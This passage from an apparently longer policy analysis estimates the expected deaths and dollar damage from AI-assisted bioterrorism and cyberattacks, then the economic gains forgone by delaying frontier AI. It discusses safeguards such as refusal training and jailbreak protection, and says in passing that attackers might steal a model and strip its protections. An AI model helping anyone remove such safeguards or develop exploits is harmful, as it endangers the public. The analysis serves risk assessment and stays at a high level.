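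People who quote the study may want to check which version they have. In the abstract on GovAI's website, Righetti gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths a year and $120 billion in damages.

### Why 1.05% of 2.5 million is not 14,000

Multiplying a yearly risk of 1.05% by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice the published figure of 14,000. The two differ because the published figure is the median of the simulations, while the 2.5 million is a mean.

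Righetti mostly uses lognormal distributions, in which values spread out by ratios rather than equal steps. If the 90% range is 100,000 to 10 million, the median is 1 million, which is ten times the lower end and a tenth of the upper end. The mean is about 2.7 million because the largest epidemics raise it. The epidemic in a typical simulation therefore kills around 1 million people, and 1.05% of that is 10,500. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the range for the yearly risk, which also stretches further upwards than downwards, raising the median of the product.

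The 26,000 figure is the better of the two for a benefit-cost calculation, which uses means. By the same method, AI adds 0.9 percentage points × 2.5 million, or about 22,500 deaths a year instead of 12,000. The full mean would be higher because 1.05% is itself a median.

The gap grows with the uncertainty. In the scenario with new pathogens, where D ranges from 100,000 to 100 million, multiplying the central values gives 130,000 deaths a year, two and a half times the published estimate of 52,000.

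### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on it and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each. The reviewers gave a range for each parameter, saw the result their answers implied, and could then replace it with a final estimate.

| Median estimate | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
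|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly risk with AI | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths a year with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

Righetti says the reviewers' medians mostly matched his own, which is fair for the levels of risk, given how wide the ranges are. But a decision about AI depends on the added deaths, and the estimates agree less on those. The reviewers as a group put them at 6,000 a year, half his figure, and the experts put them at only 2,000. The 2,000 deserves little weight because subtracting medians from a panel of six is a crude method. However, the experts also gave a lower estimate of how many people AI would make capable, 350,000 in total compared with Righetti's 981,000.

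The reviewers were also not independent of him. He recruited the experts himself, aiming for a variety of views, while the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. The reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning and numbers before answering, which tends to pull estimates together. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become terrorists, and two thought they were more likely.

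### How many people would try

That last dispute concerns R, the parameter with the weakest evidence. Righetti's 90% range for biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year, a factor of 100. If people in every group were ten times as likely to make an attempt, the risk would be about ten times as high. D has an equally wide range, but it can be compared with centuries of epidemics.

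Historical data on attempts are sparse. One database has 13 cases of individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, about half of them with science degrees. Given a population of some 21 million science graduates, that half amounts to roughly one graduate in 100 million a year. A second collection, which lists organisations, gives about one in 450 million, but its only strong case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which Righetti's definition of a lone attacker excludes. His central rate for science graduates is one in 33 million, three times the first figure and more than ten times the second.

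He has reasons for a higher estimate. Plots that people abandon or the police quietly stop may never appear in a database. The public record shows about eight incidents in the United States this century involving the poison ricin, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

If Righetti's rates hold for everyone in the three groups, about 2.6 people a year start a serious attempt somewhere in the world, or more than 80 since 1993. If both that figure and the database are right, the public record has missed at least five in six attempts, which is possible but a lot to assume. Most of the implied attempts come from people without science degrees, who would nearly always fail, so removing those attempts from the estimate would cut the baseline risk by only 6%.

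Comparisons with other violence also suggest that the rate is somewhat high. Righetti's sources imply that about one American adult in 66 million commits a public mass shooting each year, and he thinks epidemic terrorism is probably less than a tenth as common. Yet his rate for science graduates is twice the rate of mass shootings. Part of the difference is that R includes anyone who works on a plot for a month, while the shooting figure includes only completed attacks.

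The report's appendix contains a much lower estimate, one person in a billion a year. It may date from an earlier stage of the work, since Righetti writes there that he is still collecting superforecasters' answers. The appendix and the main text also differ in their comparison with plots to kill a US president. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million adults a year, while the main text gives 32. The appendix figure is correct, because 32 plots since the Second World War, among an average of 175 million adults, is about one per 400 million a year. The main text therefore makes attempts look about 30 times as common in that comparison as they were.

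The next table recalculates the risk from the central values, changing one assumption at a time. The added risk uses unrounded figures.

| Assumption | Baseline | With AI | Added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values as published | 0.16% | 1.14% | 0.97 |
| AI makes nobody likelier to try | 0.16% | 0.69% | 0.53 |
| AI raises only science graduates' technical success | 0.16% | 0.47% | 0.31 |
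| Half of non-biologists get past other barriers | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.76 |
| Biologists try no more often than science graduates do in the baseline | 0.05% | 0.92% | 0.86 |
| One non-biologist in a billion tries, two with AI | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.16 |

Only about a third of the added risk follows directly from the laboratory result that defines the AI case. The rest depends on Righetti's judgments about who else benefits and who becomes more likely to try an attack. Nearly half of it disappears if AI has no effect on people's willingness to attack. A company can't measure that willingness by testing its model, and Righetti suggests government agencies with private information are better placed to estimate it more precisely.

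The parameters also reinforce each other. In his simulations, deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' technical success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises to one per million. If both rise, deaths exceed 100,000. A wave of publicity about bioterrorism would therefore do much more harm if AI had already made the work easier.

### What the laboratory trial changes

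The figure of 14,000 deaths applies only if AI has crossed both thresholds, so it shouldn't be quoted as the toll of current models. If there is a one-in-five chance that current models have crossed them, and models that haven't crossed them add no deaths, the expected increase is a fifth of the 12,000 added deaths, or 2,400 a year.

The randomised trial with novices, described in the previous section, comes closest to testing the first threshold, and it found no significant benefit from the models of mid-2025. If its two groups were about equal in size, a standard calculation puts the true effect between a 10-point loss and a 7-point gain, a range that excludes the 10-point gain Righetti's threshold requires. The AI case therefore probably did not yet apply to those models and tasks. The threshold differs from the trial in giving people three months instead of eight weeks and setting a harder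 goal.

But the trial could easily have missed a smaller gain that still matters. Raising science graduates' technical success rate by 5 percentage points, and changing nothing else, adds 0.16 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 3,900 expected deaths a year.

The trial also informs only one of the six parameters, and only for novices. If AI gave novices no help but doubled the success of trained biologists, as Righetti assumes, the yearly risk would still rise from 0.16% to 0.28%. A trial with trained biologists would test that assumption, though it would need enough participants to detect a modest improvement in a group that often succeeds without AI.

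### Attackers and disasters outside the model

Righetti leaves out states, terrorist organisations and any group of more than five, as well as accidents and attacks with agents that don't spread from person to person. He suggests reading his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI that reaches his thresholds. The estimate does cover only some of the possible attackers, but the number may still be too high, because overestimating the rate of attempts could outweigh everything he omits.

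An analyst also can't simply scale the model up for larger groups, because each kind of attacker needs its own estimates. Larger groups have more money and skill, so AI may add less to their chances of success. There are also far fewer of them, and they choose their weapons for different reasons. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread, perhaps because an epidemic would also kill their own supporters.

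*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic AI risk is an incomplete list of possible catastrophes, and that people tend to fill the list from past experience. It proposes a process in which one team writes detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams repeat the process as they learn more.

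US insurers already do something like this for terrorism. Under a federal programme, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material across part of Atlanta.

The simplest mathematics in the paper comes from insurance. Total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the number of disasters and their sizes are independent, the expected loss is the expected number multiplied by the mean size. Righetti's first five parameters give the expected number of disasters for a single scenario, and D gives the size. An analyst who relied only on observed disasters would put that scenario's contribution at zero, since no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic.

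The two methods therefore guard against different mistakes. Righetti's breakdown lets readers find the weak number in one scenario, as with R. Carpenter and colleagues' proposed process makes overlooking a whole class of attacker less likely. They also want the people who imagine disasters to be independent of those who estimate the risk of each one, whereas Righetti did both himself.

Underwriters would have no claims data on AI-enabled pandemics, however, and their estimate of how many people would try might be no better than his. Detailed stories can also make an event feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect the opposite, that spelling out an implausible disaster will temper excessive pessimism. Insurers could test which effect occurs by giving one group of underwriters a scenario in outline and another group the same scenario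 in full, then comparing their prices.

The scenarios added together must also not overlap. An analyst could add a separate estimate for terrorist organisations to Righetti's figure for lone attackers, but adding the 2025 survey's forecast for all human-caused epidemics would count the lone attackers twice.

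## Estimating the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks

Righetti's bioterrorism model estimates deaths, while most estimates of cyber damage are in dollars. Cyberattacks mainly stop work and destroy data, losses that company accounts, insurance claims and victim surveys record in money. These estimates often leave out deaths, so the lack of a death toll doesn't mean that nobody would die. Lukosiute and colleagues class deaths as an "indirect" cost and exclude them from their total for global cybercrime, and Halstead and Righetti exclude effects on health from their study of computer worms.

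### What the worst worms have cost

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, because two such worms from 2017 were plausibly the most expensive cyberattacks ever. They put the cost of WannaCry, a North Korean worm, at about $1 billion, and that of NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread abroad, at about $10 billion.

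Both figures are rough. The NotPetya figure relies mostly on Crosignani and colleagues, who added $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies to $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. Their total leaves out Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections, but it may overstate losses elsewhere because rival firms probably picked up some of the lost sales. Estimates of WannaCry's cost to England's National Health Service range from £5.9 million to £92 million, and extrapolating from either to a worldwide total takes a lot of guesswork.

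Both worms could have done much more harm. WannaCry contained a kill switch that a researcher triggered after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers aimed it at one country. Halstead and Righetti tried several ways of estimating a worst case. If WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours for another 13 hours, and damage had grown in proportion, the total would have reached $3.9 trillion. They reject that figure because defenders would have disconnected machines, and because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing more may add little damage. Counting only the cost of replacing destroyed computers gives $25 billion. They settle on roughly $100 billion for a worst-case worm in 2017, and $10 billion to $150 billion for one released today.

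### What AI might add

The hardest part of making such a worm is what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, which is code that takes control of very widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya didn't have to write their own, because exploits developed by the US National Security Agency had leaked a few weeks earlier.

The AI case assumes that frontier models have no safeguards, that anyone can download them, and that they enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. Survey respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 could succeed if they all put in the three months.

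To turn this capability into a risk, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the strongest states. For each class they multiply the probability that it can launch a worm by the probability that it is willing to, which gives a yearly chance of attack, p. The expected damage from the first major attack is then

[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

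The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. If only two classes posed a threat, at 10% and 20%, the chance would be 28%. Adding the two to get 30% would double-count the years in which both attack. The model stops at the first attack because later ones are hard to predict, since one big worm might frighten defenders into action or inspire imitators. On this model, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year.

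Halstead and Righetti also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025, and 13 superforecasters and four experts answered the second that winter. The experts were chosen because they were available and easy to reach. They read a shortened draft that left out Halstead and Righetti's probabilities. This was better practice than in the bioterrorism study, where reviewers saw Righetti's numbers first.

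| Median answer for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, baseline | about 12% | 5% |
| The same, with AI | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly triples, and expected damage rises two- to fivefold. But the table's estimates of worm probability and total damage are hard to reconcile. If the cost of a worm above the $10 billion threshold has a 90% range of $10 billion to $100 billion, with the lognormal shape that Righetti used for epidemics, its mean is about $40 billion. Multiplying that by the added probability gives about $12 billion a year for the experts and $4 billion for the superforecasters, whereas their direct answers about total damage imply $52 billion and $23 billion.

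Part of the gap probably comes from tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Even in the baseline, the median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, far above the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti treat as a rough ceiling. That chance alone adds about $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly damage. Halstead and Righetti find the baseline totals implausible because damage from the two big worms since 2009 averages around $1 billion a year, and they trust their other methods more.

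The lower figures are better to use for now. At $10 million per death, $4 billion to $12 billion in annual damage is equivalent to 400 to 1,200 deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 added deaths in Righetti's bioterrorism model.

### Safeguards, head starts and an overtaken forecast

The survey also covered two alternatives to releasing an unprotected model. Under the first, companies keep the model on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits and guard against jailbreaks. Under the second, the public gets that protected version while four large software companies and three vetted groups of bug hunters use an unrestricted one for four months, after which anyone can download it.

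The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both policies to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about by how much, and some thought the effect would be small. By the calculation above, removing each tenth of the added risk is worth $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion a year, so even a safeguard that only partly works could justify a substantial cost.

Respondents thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers. A capable group might steal the model, strip out its protections and sell exploits to others. Many also doubted that a four-month head start would be long enough for defenders. Halstead and Righetti estimate that users install 90% of patches for popular software within two weeks to three months, so a flaw found early in the head start could be fixed in time, but one found in the fourth month often would not be.

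The survey's dates already look too late. In the report's summary, the median expert expected the assumed capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that produced working exploits for a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call the survey's dates conservative and say it is difficult to rule out that a Mythos-level model without safeguards would meet their condition. They add that the results came from the developer's expert teams with large computing budgets, and that no single exploit met all of their criteria.

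Earlier arrival of the capability raises the expected damage. An analyst relying on the survey might have put the chance that it would exist this year at 10%, and so counted a tenth of the $4 billion to $12 billion in added damage. If Mythos justifies 50% instead, the expected added damage is five times as high, at $2 billion to $6 billion.

### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers have reason to imagine attacks that hit thousands of customers at once, because one could bankrupt them. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a worm scenario called Bashe in 2019, and Halstead and Righetti used it to check their own worst case.

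| Assumption or result | Mildest version | Severest version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices with software the worm can attack | 43% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | 30 million | about 73 million |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss through suppliers and customers | $26 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $193 billion |

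In this scenario, the worm arrives by email and reaches about 15% of the computers in a typical infected company. Cleaning each machine costs $350. In the most severe version, the worm also deletes backups. Lost productivity and consumption make up $50 billion of the $85 billion total in the mildest version, so the result depends mainly on how long businesses stay shut. Halstead and Righetti could not determine where Lloyd's got its figures for the length of these shutdowns.

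*Business Blackout*, an older scenario by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes an attack on generators in the US power grid. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the attack cuts power to 93 million people in fifteen states and the District of Columbia. SecurityBrief Asia gives the total loss as about $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in an extreme version, with insured losses of $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion. Insurers would therefore pay less than a tenth of the total, so an estimate based on insurance claims would leave out most of the damage.

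Fortune (2015) reports that Lloyd's set a benchmark likelihood of one such event in 200 years. Taken literally, that makes the expected loss about $1.2 billion a year. This figure covers the baseline risk years before language models could help an attacker, not the risk that AI adds.

### A week without power

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, GovAI, July 2026) estimates that a grid attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is 700 million person-days without power, about 10,000 times the roughly 70,000 caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid.

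The cost is $1,000 per person affected, while the main Lloyd's scenario implies about $2,600. The probability is harder to estimate than the cost. Van der Merwe examined two kinds of attack, one that damages critical equipment and one that causes a spreading blackout and then prolongs it, and found no single technical step that AI could make possible, as it might for worms. The attacker would need an organisation able to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The strongest states may already have such an organisation, but fear of retaliation restrains them outside wartime.

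He concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed at the grid alone. An AI system that let weaker groups carry it out would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look considerably easier and may make better thresholds.

Johansmeyer (2025) is more sceptical still, arguing in *Lights Out* that blackouts caused by cyberattacks have been milder and easier to repair than people feared, and that one affecting tens of millions is highly improbable. The record so far supports him, though it is short. In August 2026, the AI Safety Newsletter reported that Iranian hackers suspected of using AI had shut down a UK power plant for four days in July. That was serious for the plant, but far less severe than van der Merwe's scenario.

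### Turning outages into deaths

Neither $100 billion nor $243 billion is a death toll. To get one for a blackout, an analyst can multiply three things:

added deaths = people affected × normal death rate during the outage × proportional rise in deaths

About 0.9% of Americans die each year, so among 100 million people some 17,000 would die in an ordinary week. If the blackout raised deaths by 10%, it would kill 1,700 people. The 10% is an assumption, and the actual increase would depend on the weather, backup generators and how many people rely on medical equipment at home. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths would add $17 billion to the $100 billion economic loss. Deaths would have to rise by nearly 60% for their value to equal the economic loss.

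With a probability of one in 200 a year, those 1,700 deaths become about nine expected deaths a year, compared with thousands in the pandemic estimates. A larger rise in mortality or a more likely attack would increase the figure, but only very large changes in both would close the gap. The calculation's main weakness is its assumption about how long the outage lasts. Fuel for generators, clean water and medicines run out, so a month without power could kill far more than four times as many people as a week.

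A similar calculation works for hospital outages, with patients in place of residents. If a worm disrupted hospitals that admitted 500,000 people during the outage, and raised their death rate by a tenth from a normal 2%, it would cause 1,000 extra deaths. The analyst would also have to count people who were turned away and not treated elsewhere in time. One worm, NotPetya, has already infected every Windows system in an American hospital network. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) reports that cybercriminals once tended to avoid causing physical harm but now commonly disrupt essential services, sometimes with fatal results.

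At $10 million per death, $100 billion in damage is equal in value to 10,000 deaths, but an attack on payment systems could cost that much and kill nobody, so it wouldn't belong in a count of mass-casualty events. It is also easy to count deaths twice by adding them to a total that already includes them. Fortune lists higher mortality among the damage in the Lloyd's blackout scenario, so an analyst should check whether Lloyd's put a price on those deaths before adding them to the total.

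### Ordinary cybercrime

Single dramatic attacks account for little of what cybercrime costs. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of the global total and built their own from a British government survey of businesses, an American academic survey of individuals, and data on security spending. They arrive at about $500 billion a year:

- $200 billion in direct losses to individuals
- $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses
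- $100 billion in additional spending on defence

The 90% range is $100 billion to $1 trillion, and much of the uncertainty comes from scaling up surveys from two rich countries to the world. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats a far more famous figure of $10.5 trillion for 2025. Some of the twentyfold difference arises because that figure includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which Lukosiute and colleagues leave out. But Cybersecurity Ventures says it has been compounding the figure upward from $3 trillion in 2015, and such a projection is weak evidence about actual losses.

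If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI would need to increase that cost by only 20% to add $100 billion a year, and by 2% to add $10 billion. If AI left the $100 billion of defence spending unchanged, it would need to increase the other $400 billion by 25% to add $100 billion. Researchers could not detect increases of this size in the data, because the margin of error is several times larger. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in the labour market for fraud.

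An analyst can add most of the worm damage to this $500 billion total without counting it twice, because the total excludes business interruption, which causes most of the loss in the Bashe scenario. Clean-up and ransom payments are in both figures, but they make up only $9 billion of the $85 billion loss in the scenario's mildest version.

### From test scores to damage

Lukosiute and colleagues leave open how much AI will actually increase cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to work it out from AI models' scores on standard tests. The work comes from SaferAI, a non-profit, and applies the step-by-step method proposed in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to nine kinds of attack. For each kind, the yearly damage is

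attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

An attack succeeds only if each of a series of steps does, so small improvements compound. The steps are taken from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. In a hypothetical case, 100 groups each make five attempts a year, each attempt has five steps with a 60% chance of success per step, and a successful attack causes $1 million in damage. About 8% of attempts succeed, and the damage is roughly $40 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 70%, and increases the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per successful attack by a fifth each, about 17% of attempts succeed and the yearly damage nearly quadruples.

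Murray and colleagues first estimate every factor without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimate what each factor would be if an AI model reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, links the scores to the factors and the factors to the damage. They draw values from the network thousands of times to get a range of possible damage for each score.

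Nine cybersecurity experts supplied these estimates for one of the nine models. Language models role-playing as experts produced estimates in large numbers. Where both gave estimates, the two sets agreed fairly well on the chances of success, but the language models' estimates were more confident and implied less overall risk. The gap widened as the test tasks became harder.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. Expected damage rose significantly again when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI that could reliably complete every task in both tests. AI helped attackers most with three of the 14 tactics: getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the models, and AI did not consistently favour either amateurs or professionals.

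Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. People still estimate the link between a test score and real damage mostly by judgment, and the laboratory trial with novices showed how badly experts can misjudge that link in biology. The estimate also stops changing once AI models reach a perfect score, however much more dangerous they become. The method is more useful for finding out which factor people disagree about, and so which test to build next.

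### What defenders gain

The worm estimates include AI's help to attackers but assume no benefit to defence, although software companies can also use AI to find flaws in their own products. A benefit-cost analysis needs the net damage, after subtracting the losses that AI helps defenders prevent.

Halstead and Righetti expect the balance between attackers and defenders to change over time. With AI, both sides find flaws faster, attackers write exploits faster, and defenders write patches faster. AI does less to speed up the installation of patches, which still depends on millions of users and administrators. In one test, Mythos produced its first demonstration exploit 31 minutes after a patch became public. The risk therefore probably rises for two weeks to three months after a more capable model comes out. Defenders may start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old software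 with versions that AI has checked before release.

This makes the harm partly a one-off cost of transition. If worms add damage at a rate of $12 billion a year for three months, and better defences then cancel the increase, the loss is $3 billion. A one-year delay would only postpone that loss. At a 3% discount rate, that is worth about $90 million, or more if defenders use the year to fix software and speed up patching. But if new models keep arriving every few months, one dangerous period may run into the next, bringing the loss closer to the full $12 billion a year.

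Ordinary cybercrime could matter more than worms on the benefit side too. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 2.4% fall would save $12 billion a year, enough to offset all the added risk from worms that the experts estimated, while a rise of the same size would double the added harm. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be positive but say confirming this will take more data. As with faster vaccines, an analyst using the delay formula must count any such saving only once.

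*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI could transform American cyber defence, but only if governments, companies and non-profits put the tools to use. A hospital with two IT staff may be slow to install a patch even if AI wrote it quickly. An estimate of the defensive benefit should therefore start from how many vulnerable systems people fix, and how soon, rather than how many flaws AI finds.

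## Estimating the medical and economic gains of another year of progress

The damage estimates for pandemics and cyberattacks cover one side of the delay formula. The other side is G, the gains people forgo because frontier progress comes a year later. An analyst can easily overestimate G greatly, either by including gains that existing models would bring anyway or by treating delayed gains as permanently lost.

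### New models and existing ones

Existing models would remain available during a delay in frontier development. Hospitals could keep introducing the systems they have already bought, and programmers could keep learning to use this year's coding tools. Suppose AI would raise world output by 0.3% next year, with 0.2 percentage points coming from firms adopting existing models. A one-year delay would then put only the remaining 0.1 points at risk.

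How much firms would lose from a year's delay depends on what is holding them back. Firms still working out how to use existing models would lose little at first, while firms waiting for a model reliable enough to settle insurance claims without supervision would lose a full year of gains. Attackers would also keep the existing models, so an analyst who leaves the benefits of those models out of G, the gain from another year of progress, must also leave their risks out of the added risk.

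### Late gains and lost gains

Suppose a new medicine will save 20,000 lives a year from the day regulators approve it. If approval comes a year late, 20,000 people die who would have lived, and after that the medicine saves as many people each year as it would have anyway. Even if doctors prescribe it for thirty years, the total loss from the delay is 20,000 lives, not 20,000 a year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The cure fully benefited later patients, but it could not undo his father's death.

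Delay affects economic growth in a similar way. Suppose frontier progress adds 0.1 percentage points to growth each year for ten years and then adds nothing more. If it starts a year late, output is about 0.1% lower in each of those ten years than it would have been, and it catches up in the eleventh. Before discounting, the shortfalls add up to 1% of a year's output. That equals one year of the full gain, the same loss as when a medicine arrives a year late. If AI permanently raises the growth rate, output never catches up, and the total loss depends on how far ahead the analyst looks and how heavily they discount later years.

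The formula also counts one year of added risk, so the gains and the risk have to come from the same AI. Comparing the gains realized in 2036 with the risk from 2027 models would bias the result against a delay, because the 2036 models will also bring risks.

### Growth forecasts

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy. Everyone gave an overall forecast and then forecasts for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030.

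On average, the economists gave a 39% probability to the slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant. They gave 47% to the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. They gave 14% to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days.

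The table shows the median forecasts of yearly growth in US output, with the two AI groups combined.

| Group | Final sample | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

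Although most respondents expect much more capable AI, the overall growth forecasts barely differ from the 2.4% average of the past five years. Economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason, but also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to noticeably raise productivity. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth to 2029 would be 1.2% or lower, about half the recent rate, and some thought that unrest or a mass exit from work could hold the economy back.

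The economists' medians imply US output in 2050 of $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion overall. A one-year delay would cost much less than the $11 trillion difference between these two forecasts. If the United States were on the rapid path but started a year late, its output would be lower by one year's extra growth, or 0.8% to 1%. With output now at about $30 trillion, that is $240 billion to $300 billion for each year that it stays behind. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, so it contributes about $34 billion to $42 billion a year to the expected value of G. The two more likely scenarios would add something to that, though with less growth in each.

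Experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Better evidence on how firms use AI would therefore narrow the range for G more than better forecasts of AI's abilities would.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 are in the final sample. The economists among them were younger and more often European than the economists invited, though reweighting their responses to correct for this changed the results little. The researchers also warn against attributing the gap between their scenarios to AI alone.

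### Why productivity estimates differ so much

Other economists have tried to calculate the gain instead of asking people to forecast it. Many estimate the share of the economy's work that AI can profitably do, then multiply it by the percentage saved on that work. If AI takes over tasks worth 5% of output and cuts their cost by 15%, productivity rises by 0.75%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years.

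Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. This is the lowest such estimate that Karger and colleagues cite in their review. Acemoglu judged that most of the tasks AI could then affect were low in value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. In the same year, Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points, and Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points using estimates of the tasks GPT-4 could do with extra software. A later OECD study put the gain in labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI.

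| Estimate | Added productivity growth (points a year) | US output lost for each year the economy is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | $21 billion |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.25–0.6 | $75–180 billion |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | $120–390 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5–1.3 | $150–390 billion |

The last column assumes that all of the gain requires new models. If half of it comes from existing models, the loss is half as large.

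AI progress since 2024 has weakened Acemoglu's assumptions about what AI can do. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how AI systems went from software tasks lasting seconds or minutes to projects that need several hours of continuous work. If AI could now profitably take over tasks worth 10% of output and save 30% on each, the same multiplication would give 0.3 points a year, four times as much. But Acemoglu's doubts about how soon better AI would raise productivity still look reasonable, because economic statistics have moved much less than AI test scores.

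At the other extreme, some economic models predict explosive growth once AI can automate research as well as production, because each discovery then helps to produce the next. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of growth far above historical rates at about 50% by 2100, if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Even a small chance of such growth matters for G. A 5% chance of adding 10 points to growth raises expected growth by 0.5 points, seven times Acemoglu's figure. An analyst who measures risk by mean deaths, which include deaths from rare but enormous epidemics, should also include unlikely but enormous gains when averaging the benefits.

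### More activity, and not much more output

Measured evidence of economic gains from AI is still limited. US total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year over the five years to 2025. The economists in Karger's survey expect 1.2% a year to 2029, and official forecasters expect about 0.8%. According to the survey paper, AI's effect on the whole economy remains hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations, although studies of single firms find that AI raises productivity.

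That is consistent with the higher estimates. If AI added 0.3 percentage points to growth in one year out of five, the five-year average would rise by only 0.06 points, too little to distinguish from noise. But it means analysts can't yet take G from the national accounts, and many use measures of activity instead.

The number of AI-related papers is a risky measure of how much AI benefits science. Jedlička reports that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. Across the *Nature* journals, the number of papers that mention artificial intelligence grew more than seventyfold in ten years. These counts include papers about AI as well as discoveries made with it. People also use AI to write papers, and by one estimate it helped write up to 22% of published computer science papers by September 2024. A quarter more papers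 could therefore add far less than a quarter more useful knowledge. An analyst who includes AI-assisted science in G should count end results, such as treatments that work.

### What AI has done for drugs so far

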